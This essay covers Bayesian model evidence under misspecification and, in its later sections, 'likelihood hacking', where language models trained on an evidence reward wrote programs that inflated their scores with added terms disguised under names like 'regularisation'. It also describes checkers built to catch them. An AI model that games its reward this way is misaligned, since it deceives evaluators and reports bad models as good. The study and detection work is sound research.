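This is the average number of nats per observation that a forecaster loses by using f instead of g. It is zero if the two match and positive otherwise. For a model with parameters, we use the values that minimize the divergence. After n independent observations, the log evidence for model 1 exceeds that for model 2 by roughly n(D₂ − D₁), plus noise and some slower-growing terms, where D₁ and D₂ are the two models' divergences. So with enough data, the evidence normally favours the candidate with the smaller divergence.

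Only the difference between the divergences matters, so the winning model can be a very poor one. Suppose a fair coin gives 50 heads in 100 tosses, and the only candidate models put the probability of heads at 90% and 95%. The evidence favours the 90% model by about 75 trillion to 1.

### How noise turns into certainty

Suppose two formulas are equally wrong. Their predictions differ by half a standard deviation of the noise at every data point, and the true curve runs exactly midway between them. Each observation then changes the log Bayes factor by a random amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. These changes form a random walk, so after n observations the log Bayes factor has a standard deviation of 0.5√n nats, which is 5 nats after 100 observations and 50 nats after 10,000.

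If the formulas start out equally probable, a gap of 4.6 nats in log evidence gives one of them a posterior probability of 99%. With 10,000 observations, the gap is smaller than that in only 7% of datasets. In the other 93%, chance determines which formula looks almost certain, and collecting more data makes this problem worse.

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, proved that whenever two models are equally wrong and make different predictions, one of them tends to get nearly all the posterior probability as the dataset grows, whether or not the models have free parameters. In their simplest example, the data are tosses of a fair coin, and the candidate models give heads a 40% and a 60% chance. One or the other gets a posterior probability above 99% in 73% of datasets with 1,000 tosses, 91% of those with 10,000, and 99% of those with a million.

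Exact ties are rare, so Yang and Zhu also made one candidate slightly better by changing 40% to 42%. The better coin now gains 0.007 nats per toss on average. After 1,000 tosses its average lead is 7.4 nats, but the noise has a standard deviation of 11.5 nats. The worse coin gets a posterior probability above 99% in 14.8% of datasets, and this chance stays above 1% for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611. The method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable", although the better coin eventually wins because its average lead grows in proportion to the number of tosses, n, while the noise grows only in proportion to √n.

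The 1/K bound from the section on large searches does not apply here, because the true model is not among those compared. The problem also depends on the candidates being wrong in opposite directions. When Yang and Zhu compared coins of 40% and 42%, the comparison correctly favored the 42% coin.

### Evolutionary trees, economies and brains

Yang and Zhu were trying to explain why Bayesian methods can give near-certain support to conflicting family trees of species. To reconstruct how species are related, biologists compare possible trees, each combined with a model of how DNA changes along the branches. The first such Bayesian calculation, for five species of great apes, gave its tree a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 DNA positions. Probabilities this high are now so common that many biologists report a probability only when it is below 100%. Yet the tree that receives this support can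 change when biologists use a different model of DNA change or a different sample of species.

To reproduce the effect, Yang and Zhu simulated DNA from a known tree of four species in which one branch was very short. Some positions changed faster than others, but they analyzed the data as if all changed at the same rate. All three candidate trees were therefore wrong as statistical models, although one had the right shape.

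| DNA positions | True tree given less than 1% | A wrong tree given more than 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% of datasets | 3.8% of datasets |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

The short branch makes the right tree hard to identify, and a million positions are enough to do it. But a biologist with 10,000 positions would have had a one-in-six chance of being almost certain of a wrong tree.

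Nobody knows the true model for real data, so Oelrich, Ding and colleagues tested whether confident conclusions hold when the data change slightly, in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020). They used the bootstrap, which builds new datasets by drawing from the original one with replacement. Their first case was a well-known model of the US economy by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters, who had compared it with eight variants. One variant had a posterior probability of 0.99. In 35% of 1,000 bootstrap datasets, some model had a probability above 0.99, but it was not always the same one, and five different models reached that level. Smets and Wouters seem not to have been convinced by the original figure either, since they kept using their base model, which had a probability of 0.01.

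The second case used brain scans of 25 people listening to speech. The published analysis gave a probability of 1.00 that the sound signal enters a network of three brain regions through one particular region. In a noticeable share of the bootstrap datasets, the evidence favored a different region just as conclusively.

These tests suggest misspecification but don't prove it. Evidence should change with the data, and bootstrap datasets repeat some observations, which can exaggerate the swings. Still, a scientist who reads 1.00 as near-certainty would not expect a slightly different group of volunteers to give 1.00 for a rival theory.

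Oelrich and colleagues also worked out where the swings come from in linear regression. If both models assume the same noise variance and have wide priors, the variance of the log Bayes factor is approximately

r × d² + ½ × r² × u

Here d² is the sum of the squared differences between the two models' best predictions, divided by the assumed noise variance; u is the number of adjustable coefficients that the models do not share; and r is the true noise variance divided by the assumed one. For the two formulas above, d² is 10,000 × 0.25 = 2,500, which gives the standard deviation of 50 nats. If the true noise variance were twice the assumed one, the standard deviation would be at least 71 nats.

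The formula implies worse results for searches that seek varied candidates. Adding or removing one term of a regression changes little, so d² and u stay small. But both become large when a language model proposes several unrelated mechanisms for the same data.

### When the evidence prefers needless complexity

In these examples the better model is eventually chosen. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a regression problem in which more data can make the choice of model worse. They tossed a fair coin for each data point. On heads, x was a random number between −1 and 1, and y was pure noise around zero. On tails, x and y were zero. The candidates were polynomials of degree 0 to 50, all of which assumed that the noise was the same at every x.

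In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, the best candidate was the flat line y = 0, which was the true average, and half the points lay exactly on it. But as the data accumulated, the posterior moved to polynomials of ever higher degree, which predicted y poorly. When they made the noise constant, so that the models were right, the same method worked very well.

The flat line can describe the noise only with a single width, which is too wide at zero and too narrow elsewhere. A collection of wiggly polynomials can do better because the curves all pass near the origin and disagree elsewhere. Their averaged forecast is therefore narrow at zero and wide away from it, like the real data. Evidence adds up the log scores of such averaged forecasts, so it favors the complicated models for matching a pattern in the noise. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that ordinary Bayesian inference is fine for getting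 a good log score, but it gives a wrong answer about which terms belong in the equation.

In the main experiment, only four variables mattered out of 50 or 100. Ordinary Bayesian inference did badly on the misspecified data until the sample was large, and it needed more data to recover with 100 variables than with 50. A search that keeps adding candidates could therefore keep delaying the recovery.

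Their repair is to temper the posterior by raising the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

p(θ|D) ∝ p(D|θ)^η × p(θ)

With η = 1 this is Bayes's theorem, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. A rate of 0.4 makes 100 observations count like 40. Their SafeBayes method chooses η in three steps:

1. For each of a range of values of η, go through the data in order and compute the tempered posterior after each observation.
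2. Draw a single set of parameters at random from that posterior, and find its expected log loss on the next observation.
3. Add up these losses and keep the η with the smallest total.

The wiggly polynomials gained an advantage when their differing predictions were averaged, and scoring single draws removes it. With 100 points, the method chose a rate η of about 0.4 for the polynomials and predicted well. In the main experiment it needed about twice as much data as with a correct model, which is reasonable when half the points carry almost no information. Choosing η by maximising the evidence failed, as did choosing the model by the Akaike or Bayesian information criterion or by several forms of cross-validation.

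Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen" and say that whether real data behave this way needs further study. The effect also shrinks when the easy points are close to zero rather than exactly zero. Tempering does not eliminate chance wins among equally wrong models. A fixed rate of 0.4 would reduce the 50-nat standard deviation to 20, and one model would still look 99% certain in about four datasets out of five.

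Misspecification can also distort a model's error bars without changing its predictions. In *Cross Validation and Maximum Likelihood estimations of hyper-parameters of Gaussian processes*, Bachoc (2013) studied a Gaussian process whose correlation function may be wrong. This function sets how quickly the curve can vary, and the analyst estimates only the overall variance, which affects the width of the error bars. Maximising the evidence is the best method if the correlation function is right, since the estimate is then as precise as any unbiased estimate can be. Bachoc found that cross-validation gives error bars that better match the actual errors when the function is wrong, because it sets the variance from the errors on left-out points.

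### Two causal directions with the same score

More data can eventually separate two models with different divergences. They cannot separate models that give every possible dataset the same probability.

Suppose a biologist examines six cells and records whether a gene is active (X) and whether the cell is inflamed (Y). Three cells have both, one has only the active gene, and two have neither. One model says the gene influences inflammation, and the other says inflammation influences the gene. The first model needs a probability for X and a probability for Y in each state of X, and the second needs the same with X and Y swapped. Either model can represent any association between X and Y.

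These models are small Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of arrows between variables with a probability table for each variable. Heckerman, Geiger and Chickering (2013), in *Learning Bayesian Networks*, describe a score for such networks, developed in the 1990s, whose priors all come from one prior network. As a result, networks that can represent the same distributions get the same score, a property called score equivalence. For the six cells, one can build such a prior by imagining that the biologist has already seen one cell of each of the four kinds. The evidence is then

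X → Y: 1/84 × 1/20 × 1/3 = 1/5,040

Y → X: 1/105 × 1/4 × 1/12 = 1/5,040

The first factor in each line is the probability of the data on the cause, and the other two are the probabilities of the data on the effect, one for each state of the cause. The same equality holds for any number of cells. *A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures* (2013) proves that the maximum likelihood and the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria also give equivalent networks equal scores.

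The models predict different results from switching the gene off. If the gene influences inflammation, a cell with the gene switched off has an estimated 25% chance of being inflamed. If inflammation influences the gene instead, switching the gene off doesn't affect inflammation, and the estimated chance stays at 50%.

A careless choice of prior can hide the tie. With a separate uniform prior on every probability, the evidence is 1/6,300 for X → Y and 1/6,720 for Y → X. This small preference for X → Y comes entirely from the priors, but a search that keeps the highest-scoring model would report it as a discovery. Some larger networks imply different patterns of association, so passive data can settle some causal questions. Stronger assumptions about the form of the noise can also break ties, but the conclusion depends on those assumptions.

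### Formulas that noise hides

Noise can also make the true formula impossible to identify, even when it is among the candidates. *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* studies when this happens by generating data from a known formula, adding noise, and checking whether any other formula gets a higher posterior probability than the true one.

With one formula and 100 data points, the true formula always ranked first when the noise was low. Once the standard deviation of the noise passed about 0.6, the true formula ranked below another formula on some of the 40 datasets at each noise level, and above 2 this happened on nearly all of them. At about 3, most of the formulas the search visited were trivial, such as a constant.

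The limit arises because the true formula competes with the constant, which has a much higher model prior. The Bayesian information criterion gives a rough estimate of this limit. Let V be the variance of the true formula's values, s the standard deviation of the noise, and N the number of points. The true formula's advantage in fit is about (N/2) log(1 + V/s²) nats. Suppose its log prior is 20 nats lower than the constant's and it has two more parameters, which lowers its score by another log N nats. With 100 points, the constant then wins on average once s exceeds about 1.25√V. With 400 points, the limit rises to about 2.7√V. These are upper bounds, because a third formula may overtake the true one at a lower noise level.

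No other method can do better on average if the true formulas are drawn from the same prior, because the posterior then uses all the available information. Subject knowledge could move the limit by raising the true formula's prior probability. Oddly, predictions are worst near the transition and suffer little on either side of it. The search finds the true formula when noise is low, and high noise hides the errors of a simpler one.

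Guimerà and Sales-Pardo add that near the limit, many formulas have almost the same score but describe the data in incompatible ways. They think this situation, called a Rashomon set, is normal with real data. A search that reports only its top formula would then leave out many others that scored almost as well.

### Checking models as well as ranking them

A good explanation needs more than a high score. It should describe a mechanism, meaning the parts of a system and how they affect one another, so that someone can work out what would happen if a part changed. Those predictions should hold when an experimenter makes the change or when new conditions occur naturally. For example, Einstein's theory predicted the bending of starlight as well as Mercury's orbit, and astronomers tested the bending in 1919. The fitted model should also produce data that look like the real data.

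Statisticians test the last requirement with a posterior predictive check. They draw parameter values from the posterior, simulate a dataset from each draw, and compare some feature of the simulated datasets with the same feature of the real one. If 1,000 tosses give 520 heads and the candidates are the 40% and 60% coins, the evidence favours the 60% coin by 11 million to 1. The check still rejects that coin, because it should give about 600 heads, with a standard deviation of 15.5, and 520 is more than five standard deviations below that.

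Real failures can be subtler. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* reports on a dated family tree of horseflies. The parameter estimates passed a calibration test that used data simulated from the model itself. But trees simulated from the fitted model had a slightly different ratio of outer to inner branch lengths than the inferred trees. This difference revealed a poor assumption about how the tree grows.

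Andrew Gelman and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013) that such checks should be central to Bayesian work. They reject the idea that science advances by computing the probabilities of rival theories. An analyst usually knows beforehand that every candidate is false, so the probability that one is true is of little interest. In their view, the analyst applies Bayes's theorem to work out what follows from a model's assumptions, looks for ways the data contradict those consequences, and uses the failures to build a better model.

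Many Bayesians would reply that a failed check only shows that the list of candidates was incomplete. Yang and Zhu describe this position, which treats the extreme probabilities as a "user error". If the fair coin joins the 40% and 60% coins, it easily gets the highest probability. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo defend ranking on more general grounds. They cite Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability from a few requirements of consistent reasoning, and the argument that anyone who bets by other rules can be led into a guaranteed loss. A check also does not show which of several flawed models a scientist should use in the meantime, and with enough data almost any model will fail some check.

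This reply is right about ranking, but it works only if the list of candidates includes the true model. Yang and Zhu point out that biologists have spent three decades building richer models of evolution, and think a method should not be so sensitive to the assumed model. Adding a tree in which several species split at once, the equivalent of the fair coin, is also awkward, because such a tree may be biologically implausible and the result depends heavily on the tree's prior.

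An automated search can rank the candidates by evidence and use checks to decide whether any of them is good enough to report. But a check is weak if it uses the same data as the search. The memorising model passes every such check because each dataset it simulates is identical to the real one, but it would fail on a new experiment.

### Experiments that separate the rivals

The Model Discovery Agent, the 2026 system by Kevin Murphy, builds new experiments into the search. It repeats the following cycle:

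1. It fits each candidate and weights it by its estimated evidence.
2. It looks for the experiment on which the weighted candidates disagree most, as a substitute for the one expected to be most informative about which is right.
3. It runs that experiment and compares the result with the best model's prediction.
4. If the error is too large, it asks a language model for new candidates, scores them and discards the weakest.

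In the six-cell problem, the experiment would be to switch the gene off, because the two causal models predict different results. The third step is as important as the second. If every candidate is wrong, an experiment for which their predictions differ greatly also makes the log Bayes factor more variable, as the formula from Oelrich and colleagues shows, and can make a bad model look certain. A large prediction error gives the system a reason to reject the winning model.

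*Model Discovery Agent* tests the system in three simulated sciences. In chemistry, the system had to find the law relating a reaction's speed to seven inputs, such as temperature and acidity, using three starting measurements and 22 it chose. It predicted the speed under new conditions more accurately than either a rival system that combines a language model with the formula-search program PySR or a language model predicting directly from the data. In one run, poor predictions triggered new proposals after six measurements and again after 15, and one of the later proposals sharply reduced the error.

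Individual results were mixed. After 15 measurements, the system found the true formula for one law with an inhibitor and a temperature effect, but multiplied by some unnecessary factors. Its error was 0.033, within the pass mark of 0.05, while the rival's was 0.750. In another case, the true speed followed a power law in the concentration, but the system chose a curve that levels off, which can imitate a power law over a limited range. Its error was 0.115, while the rival's was 0.018.

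The second test used 30 virtual diabetes patients, each with 13 hidden variables. After two starting experiments and four chosen combinations of meals and insulin, the system predicted blood glucose under new treatments better than the alternatives, including standard numerical methods given the same data. The third test used simulated neurons with random activity. For one neuron, the error was 0.38 with models that included this randomness and 7.41 with models that left it out. Most of that gain came from including the randomness, since the models that did so performed well with either of two ways of estimating the evidence.

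These tests measure how well the system predicts the results of new interventions, which is much closer to what an explanation should provide than a fit to passive data. They do not show how much the evidence contributed, because no version of the system ranked its candidates by a different score. Murphy also deliberately does not score whether the system recovers the true mechanism, since different hidden mechanisms can make similar predictions even under intervention. If two mechanisms predict the same results for every experiment the system can run, it has no way to choose between them.

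## Programs that report scores that are not probabilities

The argument's fifth premise is that the reported score is a real probability. In most of the earlier comparisons, anyone could check on paper that a model's probabilities over all possible datasets added up to one. When a proposer writes candidates as code, the code determines what goes into the score, so the scores over all possible datasets can add up to anything.

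### How a program builds up its score

A probabilistic program is ordinary code with two extra instructions. "Sample" draws an unknown quantity from its prior, and "observe" compares a measurement with a distribution. Jacobs (2021), in *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming*, describes a simple way to run one:

1. Start with a weight of 1.
2. At each sample instruction, draw a random value.
3. At each observe instruction, multiply the weight by the probability that the distribution gives to the measurement, or by the probability density if the measurement is continuous.
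4. Run the program many times and use the final weights to average the results.

The average weight also estimates the program's evidence. For the coin of unknown bias, each run draws a value of θ, then multiplies the weight by θ for every head and by 1−θ for every tail. With 12 heads in 20 tosses, the average approaches the 3.8 in ten million from the first section.

The average is a probability if the program observes each measurement exactly once, using a proper distribution. General-purpose languages do not enforce this, because most users only want the posterior distribution of the parameters, where a constant factor in the weight cancels. In Stan, a widely used language, the program adds the logarithms of the weights instead of multiplying the weights. The *Statements* chapter of Stan's reference manual explains that the total starts at zero and that a program may add any expression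 to it. A program may also give the same variable a distribution twice.

Stan's usual shorthand for a distribution also leaves out constant terms to save time. For a normal distribution with a known standard deviation of 1, this raises the log score by 0.92 nats per measurement, so the log evidence reported for a correct model of 100 measurements could be 92 nats too high. PyMC, a Python library for Bayesian modeling, has a component called Potential that adds an arbitrary term to the log score. According to its documentation, these terms have no effect when the program simulates data. Datasets simulated from the prior therefore look the same with or without them.

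Even a natural-looking program can report a score that is not a probability. In an example from Jacobs, a program draws a person's height from a normal prior with mean 1.7 metres and standard deviation 0.5. It then tosses a coin and, if the coin lands heads, observes a measurement of 2.0 metres with an error of 0.1. The average height comes out at about 1.81 metres. When Jacobs rewrote the program in centimetres, the average was about 170, or 1.70 metres. The result changes because a run that skips the measurement has a weight of 1 in either unit, while a run that includes it is weighted by a density, which is 100 times smaller per centimetre than per metre. The total score over all possible measurements is also infinite, because the skipping branch contributes the same constant for every one of them.

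*Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (Saad, 2026) concludes that programs in these languages are best understood as defining an unnormalised measure, which is a set of non-negative weights with no fixed total. Jacobs distinguishes pragmatists, who accept this and blame the programmer for any nonsensical program, from purists, who want every program to correspond to a statistical model. Jacobs considered the problem important in theory but not a "show-stopper", since practitioners can avoid writing such programs. That was a fair answer when people wrote the programs, but an automated search keeps whatever scores well, so it can keep programs that a practitioner would have avoided.

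### Counting one measurement twice

Let Z(D) be the evidence that a program reports for dataset D. Its total over all possible datasets is

M = Σ Z(D)

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. Karwowski and colleagues say that a program commits likelihood hacking when M is not one. Their definition includes totals below one, although only an inflated score helps the program in a search.

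Suppose a program observes a single measurement y twice, using a normal distribution with a known mean and standard deviation σ. The program multiplies the density by itself, and the total becomes

M = 1 / (2σ√π)

With σ = 0.1, M is about 2.8, and the density at the peak rises from 4 to 16. With σ = 1, M is only 0.28, and the peak falls from 0.40 to 0.16. Counting twice squares the density, which raises the score only where the density exceeds one. The effect therefore depends on the units. If σ = 0.1 metres, counting twice raises the score near the peak, but in centimetres the same program has σ = 10, and counting twice lowers its score. With coin tosses, counting twice never raises the score, because no probability exceeds one.

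Dividing Z(D) by M gives a proper model, so the reported log evidence is that model's log evidence plus log M. In the example with σ = 0.1, the proper model is a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.07. If the true standard deviation is 0.1, this model is too narrow and predicts worse than the original by an average of 0.15 nats per measurement. But log M adds 1.04 nats per measurement, so the program's score rises by an average of 0.88. Over 100 independent measurements, the program would score about 88 nats higher than the original despite predicting worse.

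The 1/K bound from the section on large searches, which protects against lucky winners, also fails here. It requires a rival's probabilities to add up to at most one. If a program's scores add up to M instead, the same derivation gives a bound of only M/K, which is useless once M is larger than K.

### Training a language model on the score

In the training experiment introduced in the first section, Karwowski and colleagues tested whether a language model rewarded for log evidence would find such programs. The four-billion-parameter model wrote PyMC programs for datasets of three binary values. At each training step it wrote 160 programs for each of five prompts, and the training method compared the rewards of programs for the same prompt. The researchers estimated each program's evidence by sampling and capped the reward at 20 nats to keep training stable.

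Three binary values can form only eight datasets, so the researchers could check a program by estimating its evidence on all eight and adding up the results. They flagged the program if the logarithm of the total differed from zero by more than 0.05. They ran this check every five steps on a sample of five to ten programs.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps completed | 29 | 28 |
| Programs that ran | 17,522 | 17,042 |
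| Programs with an added score term | 804 | 606 |
| Programs with a reward above zero | 64 | 42 |
| Programs that reached the 20-nat cap | 5 | 12 |
| Highest share flagged in any one check | 12.5% | 20% |

By step 5, the check had flagged one of eight programs in each run. The log of a probability cannot exceed zero, but the outlying programs scored between 7 and 20 nats. The fair-coin model, by comparison, scores −2.1 nats on three tosses. A score of 7 nats would correspond to a probability of about 1,100. Every program that scored above 3 nats contained an added score term.

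Such programs remained rare. Only 106 of the 34,564 working programs (0.3%) had a reward above zero. This count somewhat understates the problem because a program can inflate its score and still end up below zero, as did one that added 1.39 nats and scored −0.51. The highest shares in the table come from samples so small that 20% is one or two programs. A broader check of six runs without safeguards flagged 11 of 961 programs (1.1%).

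Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,400 programs from seven untrained language models, and a rule-based classifier marked 0.8% of them as exploits. Added score terms appeared in about 4% of the programs from the training runs, but not all such terms inflate the score, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. One high-scoring program came from the first batch, presumably before training had changed the model. The experiment shows that a small model finds these exploits quickly and that they receive higher rewards. It does not show that exploits come to dominate the model's output, and they did not in a longer run with a larger model, described below.

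The programs fall into a few families:

- Some added a constant bonus. One added 9.2 nats whatever the data or parameters were, which multiplied its evidence by about 10,000 on all eight datasets. Without the bonus, its score would have been about −0.8.
- Others added a bonus that depended on the parameters, for example one that grew as the chance of a 1 approached zero. The integral over the parameters then collected most of its weight from the region with the bonus.
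- Some used the data improperly, by observing the same values twice or by calculating a parameter from the outcome that it was supposed to predict.

Many of the added terms had names such as "regularisation" or "bias prior", so a reader skimming the code could easily mistake them for normal statistical practice. In two of the ten patterns that the researchers catalogued, the bonus linked several unknown quantities. Examining the program at any single set of parameter values did not reveal the inflation, which appeared only in the full integral.

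Hacking is harder to spot with continuous data because densities can exceed one. A correct program can therefore have positive log evidence, so hacking can't be detected from the score alone.

### Three rules that keep the total at one

Adding up the evidence over every dataset works for three tosses, but 100 tosses have about 10³⁰ possible results. Karwowski and colleagues therefore defined a restricted language in which every program has a total of one. It has three rules:

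1. A program must observe each data point exactly once and may not use it in any other way beforehand. It may observe nothing except data points.
2. A program may not add free terms to the score.
3. A program may observe data only with proper distributions, so it may not add two densities together. It may mix them with weights that total one.

The second rule is not enough without the first. Saad shows that a program can imitate any added score term by observing a made-up constant. An exponential distribution with rate z has density z at zero, so observing a zero from it multiplies the weight by z, which can be any positive number. The first rule blocks this because the zero is not a data point.

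The proof builds up from the smallest programs. A program that observes one data point with a proper distribution has a total of one by definition. If it then observes a second point, that point's distribution may depend on the first, but its probabilities still total one for each value of the first. Summing over the second point and then the first therefore gives one again. If a program branches on a random draw, both branches must observe the same data points. The program's total is then a weighted average of two totals of one, which is also one. Jacobs's height program breaks this requirement because one branch skips the measurement.

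For programs whose scores are probabilities, the average log evidence over datasets from the true process equals a constant minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure of wrongness from the previous section. That average therefore rises only when the program gets closer to the true process. However, a search usually maximises the score on one dataset, so it can still overfit as described earlier.

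### Testing the checkers

Karwowski and colleagues built two checkers based on these rules. SafePyMC examines a finished PyMC model before the system computes its evidence. It rejects the model if it contains added score terms or custom densities, or if its observations are not tied to the supplied data. No checker of this kind can be complete for PyMC, because Python code can alter a model while it runs. SafeStan examines the text of a Stan program, and Stan's stricter syntax allows firmer guarantees.

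SafePyMC rejected all 20 exploits in a hand-picked set and accepted the one correct program the researchers tested. In a larger test on 37,339 generated programs, it rejected all 116 with a positive reward. The researchers then examined 108 of those numerically and found evidence of hacking in 86; the other 22 were unresolved. SafePyMC did well against known exploits, but one correct program is too small a sample to estimate how often it rejects good models.

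They also used SafeStan during 12 steps of training, translating each PyMC program into Stan first. Of 4,800 programs, eight received a penalty. A cautious preliminary filter caught five of these, which had only mentioned the forbidden component in a comment. In a separate run of 9,600 programs, another language model, GPT-5.2, judged the code instead. It labelled five programs as likelihood hacking, and its confidence was high enough to penalize three of them.

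Karwowski and colleagues conclude that SafeStan suppresses likelihood hacking under optimisation pressure. The exhaustive check flagged none of 218 programs from the SafeStan run and none of 420 from runs with the language-model judge. But at the 1.1% rate of the unprotected runs, a sample of 218 would contain none about 8% of the time by chance. The SafeStan run also used a lightweight version of the checker, without the full compiler check. The proof is a much better reason to trust the rules than this test is.

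The rules also exclude some legitimate models. To measure how many, the researchers collected 1,163 Stan models from textbooks, tutorials and public collections, and had a language model try to translate each one. When a translation succeeded, they ran both versions to confirm that the results matched. Of the 1,163 models, 721 (62%) needed little or no change. The share ranged from 49% in one collection of benchmark models to 88% in one statistician's case studies.

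The most common obstacle was a flat or improper prior, which affected 164 models. Another 40 used hand-coded mixtures, which the language could support with a built-in instruction. Fixing both would raise the compatible share to 79.5%. Many of the remaining models have specialised likelihoods, such as those for partly observed survival times.

The proposed fix for improper priors is to replace them with very wide proper ones. This makes the score a real probability but brings back the arbitrary penalty for wide priors described in "How the choice of prior changes the score". A program that uses this fix can therefore satisfy the fifth premise and still fail the first.

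### What the rules leave open

A memorising model satisfies all three rules. It observes each toss once, using a proper distribution that gives the recorded result a probability of one. The rules stop a program from reading the data before observing them, but a proposer that has seen the data can still write the values into the program as constants.

With continuous data, this kind of program has no upper limit on its score. A normal distribution centred on a recorded value with a standard deviation of one millionth has a density of about 400,000 at that value, which adds 12.9 nats to the score for each measurement. Saad gives a program whose evidence is infinite. It observes a measurement of exactly zero using a normal distribution with mean zero, whose variance comes from a prior that strongly favours tiny values. The density at zero grows fast enough as the variance shrinks to make the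 evidence infinite. This program also obeys the rules. Karwowski and colleagues accept that such cases exist in their language, but reply that they arise only for datasets with a combined probability of zero. That is correct for ideal measurements, but real instruments round their readings, so a recorded value of exactly 0.00 is ordinary.

Scoring the rounded reading would remove this loophole. Jacobs proposes that an observe instruction should specify an interval around the measurement, and then takes the limit as the interval's width shrinks to zero. If the interval instead keeps the width of the instrument's rounding, each observation contributes an ordinary probability of at most one. A narrow spike then scores no higher than any other prediction that puts all its probability inside the interval, and counting a measurement twice can never raise the score. A free score term could still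 inflate the result, so the other rules would still be necessary.

The guarantee also applies only to the exact evidence, whereas a search usually uses an estimate. A program with a total of exactly one can still receive too high a score if the estimation method works poorly on it, as the next section discusses. Karwowski and colleagues also exclude software failures such as numerical overflow.

Scoring programs on held-out data is a natural complement, because constants copied from the old data give a program no advantage on new measurements. It does not replace the rules, as a second experiment by Karwowski and colleagues shows. They trained a language model with seven billion parameters for 200 steps to write Stan programs for a regression with one input. The reward for each new data point was

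log Z(training data and new point) − log Z(training data)

averaged over eight new points. A fixed bonus appears in both terms and cancels. But a bonus that grows with each data point does not, and the language model found several of these. The best known added every squared prediction error to the score, so that worse predictions earned more. Its reward was 1,842 nats, while the average program scored −2.9.

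Programs whose scores are not probabilities never became dominant in training, because the language model settled on a small set of ordinary programs. The model also did not discover the invalid scores entirely on its own, since at least one prompt included an example that counted the data twice, though that example did not score well.

Held-out data and the three rules together block both memorised constants and added bonuses, as long as the proposer does not receive so many held-out scores that it begins to fit those points too. The subtraction still needs care, because the rules allow a program to read the number of data points. A program could assume enormous noise when it receives eight points and realistic noise when it receives nine. Each version would be a proper model, but their scores could differ by more than 40 nats. An evaluator can prevent this by fitting the program once to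 the training data and scoring every new point from that fit.

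## Errors in estimating the evidence

The argument's sixth premise is that the program computes the score accurately, but most searches have to rely on an estimate.

### Why the integral is hard

The evidence averages the likelihood over the whole prior, but the likelihood is usually high in only a tiny part of it. Suppose a model has ten parameters and the data determine each to within 1% of its prior range. A random draw from the prior then lands in the high-likelihood region about once in 10²⁰ tries. A grid with 100 values per parameter would also need 10²⁰ evaluations.

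Fitting a model avoids this problem. The standard method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, takes random steps between parameter values and accepts or rejects each step based on the ratio of two posterior densities. Both densities are divided by the evidence, so it cancels. Scientists can therefore routinely fit models whose evidence they cannot calculate.

### Replacing the posterior with a bell curve

The Laplace approximation finds the peak of the posterior, measures how sharply the density curves there, and replaces the posterior with a bell curve of the same height and curvature. The volume under a bell curve has a known formula, which gives

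log p(D|M) ≈ log p(D|θ\*) + log p(θ\*) + (d/2) log 2π + ½ log det Σ

where θ\* is the peak, d is the number of parameters, and Σ is the bell curve's covariance matrix.

For the coin of unknown bias with 12 heads in 20 tosses, the estimate is only 0.04 nats too high. With 20 heads, the peak is at θ = 1, the edge of the allowed range, so half of the bell curve falls outside it. The estimate is then 2.5 nats too high. Using the log odds, log[θ/(1−θ)], instead of θ makes the estimate for the same 20 heads only 0.08 nats too low. The model and data are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of coordinate.

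A posterior with several peaks causes a different error. Lotfi and colleagues consider measurements with mean sin(w) and standard deviation 1, where w has a uniform prior from −α to α. The sine function repeats every 2π, so the posterior is a row of identical peaks. Widening the prior lowers the prior density at each peak but adds more peaks, so the true evidence stays roughly constant. The Laplace approximation includes only one peak, so its estimate falls in proportion to 1/α. If the prior covers ten periods and each contains two separate peaks, the estimate is too low by a factor of 20, or 3.0 nats in log evidence.

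An automated search can easily produce formulas whose posteriors have several equivalent peaks. In a sum of five exponential decays with identical priors, the terms can be reordered without changing the formula, so the posterior has 120 equivalent peaks. Counting only one of them underestimates the log evidence by 4.8 nats.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) simplifies the Laplace approximation further by dropping every term that does not grow with the number of data points, n:

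log p(D|M) ≈ log p(D|θ̂) − (d/2) log n

Here θ̂ is the best-fitting value. The BIC takes little compute, but it leaves out the prior. In the earlier problem with one extra term, the BIC matches the exact evidence only if the prior's standard deviation is about the same as the noise in one measurement. If the prior is 100 times wider, the BIC overestimates the larger model's log evidence by about 4.6 nats, and more data do not reduce this error.

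Because the BIC ignores the prior, it has the advantage that a proposer cannot raise it by tightening its priors. However, like the fractional score, the BIC applies the same penalty to every parameter. If 100 data points determine the frequency of a wave to within a millionth of its prior range, the penalty is about 13.8 nats in the exact log evidence but 2.3 in the BIC. A search that maximizes the BIC will therefore favour formulas that rely heavily on one finely tuned constant to fit the data.

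### Bounds and samples

Evidence bounds and many sampling methods start from the same calculation. The program chooses a distribution q that is easy to sample, draws θ from it, and computes the ratio

R = p(D|θ) p(θ) / q(θ)

The average of R over many draws is the evidence, if q covers every region where the posterior has any probability. The average of log R is at most the log evidence, because the average of a logarithm cannot exceed the logarithm of the average. This average of log R is the standard evidence lower bound. It is below the log evidence by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between q and the posterior, so it is loose when q has the wrong shape.

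An importance-weighted bound averages K values of R before taking the logarithm. It approaches the log evidence as K grows, but slowly if a few rare draws have very large ratios. Apart from sampling noise, a search that maximizes either bound cannot overestimate a model's evidence, but it can underestimate the evidence for a good model whose posterior has a shape that is hard to approximate. The Laplace approximation and the BIC can overestimate or underestimate the evidence.

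Sequential Monte Carlo replaces the single jump from q to the posterior with many small steps:

1. It draws a population of parameter values from the prior.
2. It raises the likelihood to a small power and weights each value accordingly. The average weight estimates how much the integral changes in this step.
3. It copies values with high weights, drops those with low weights, and moves the copies apart with a few random steps.
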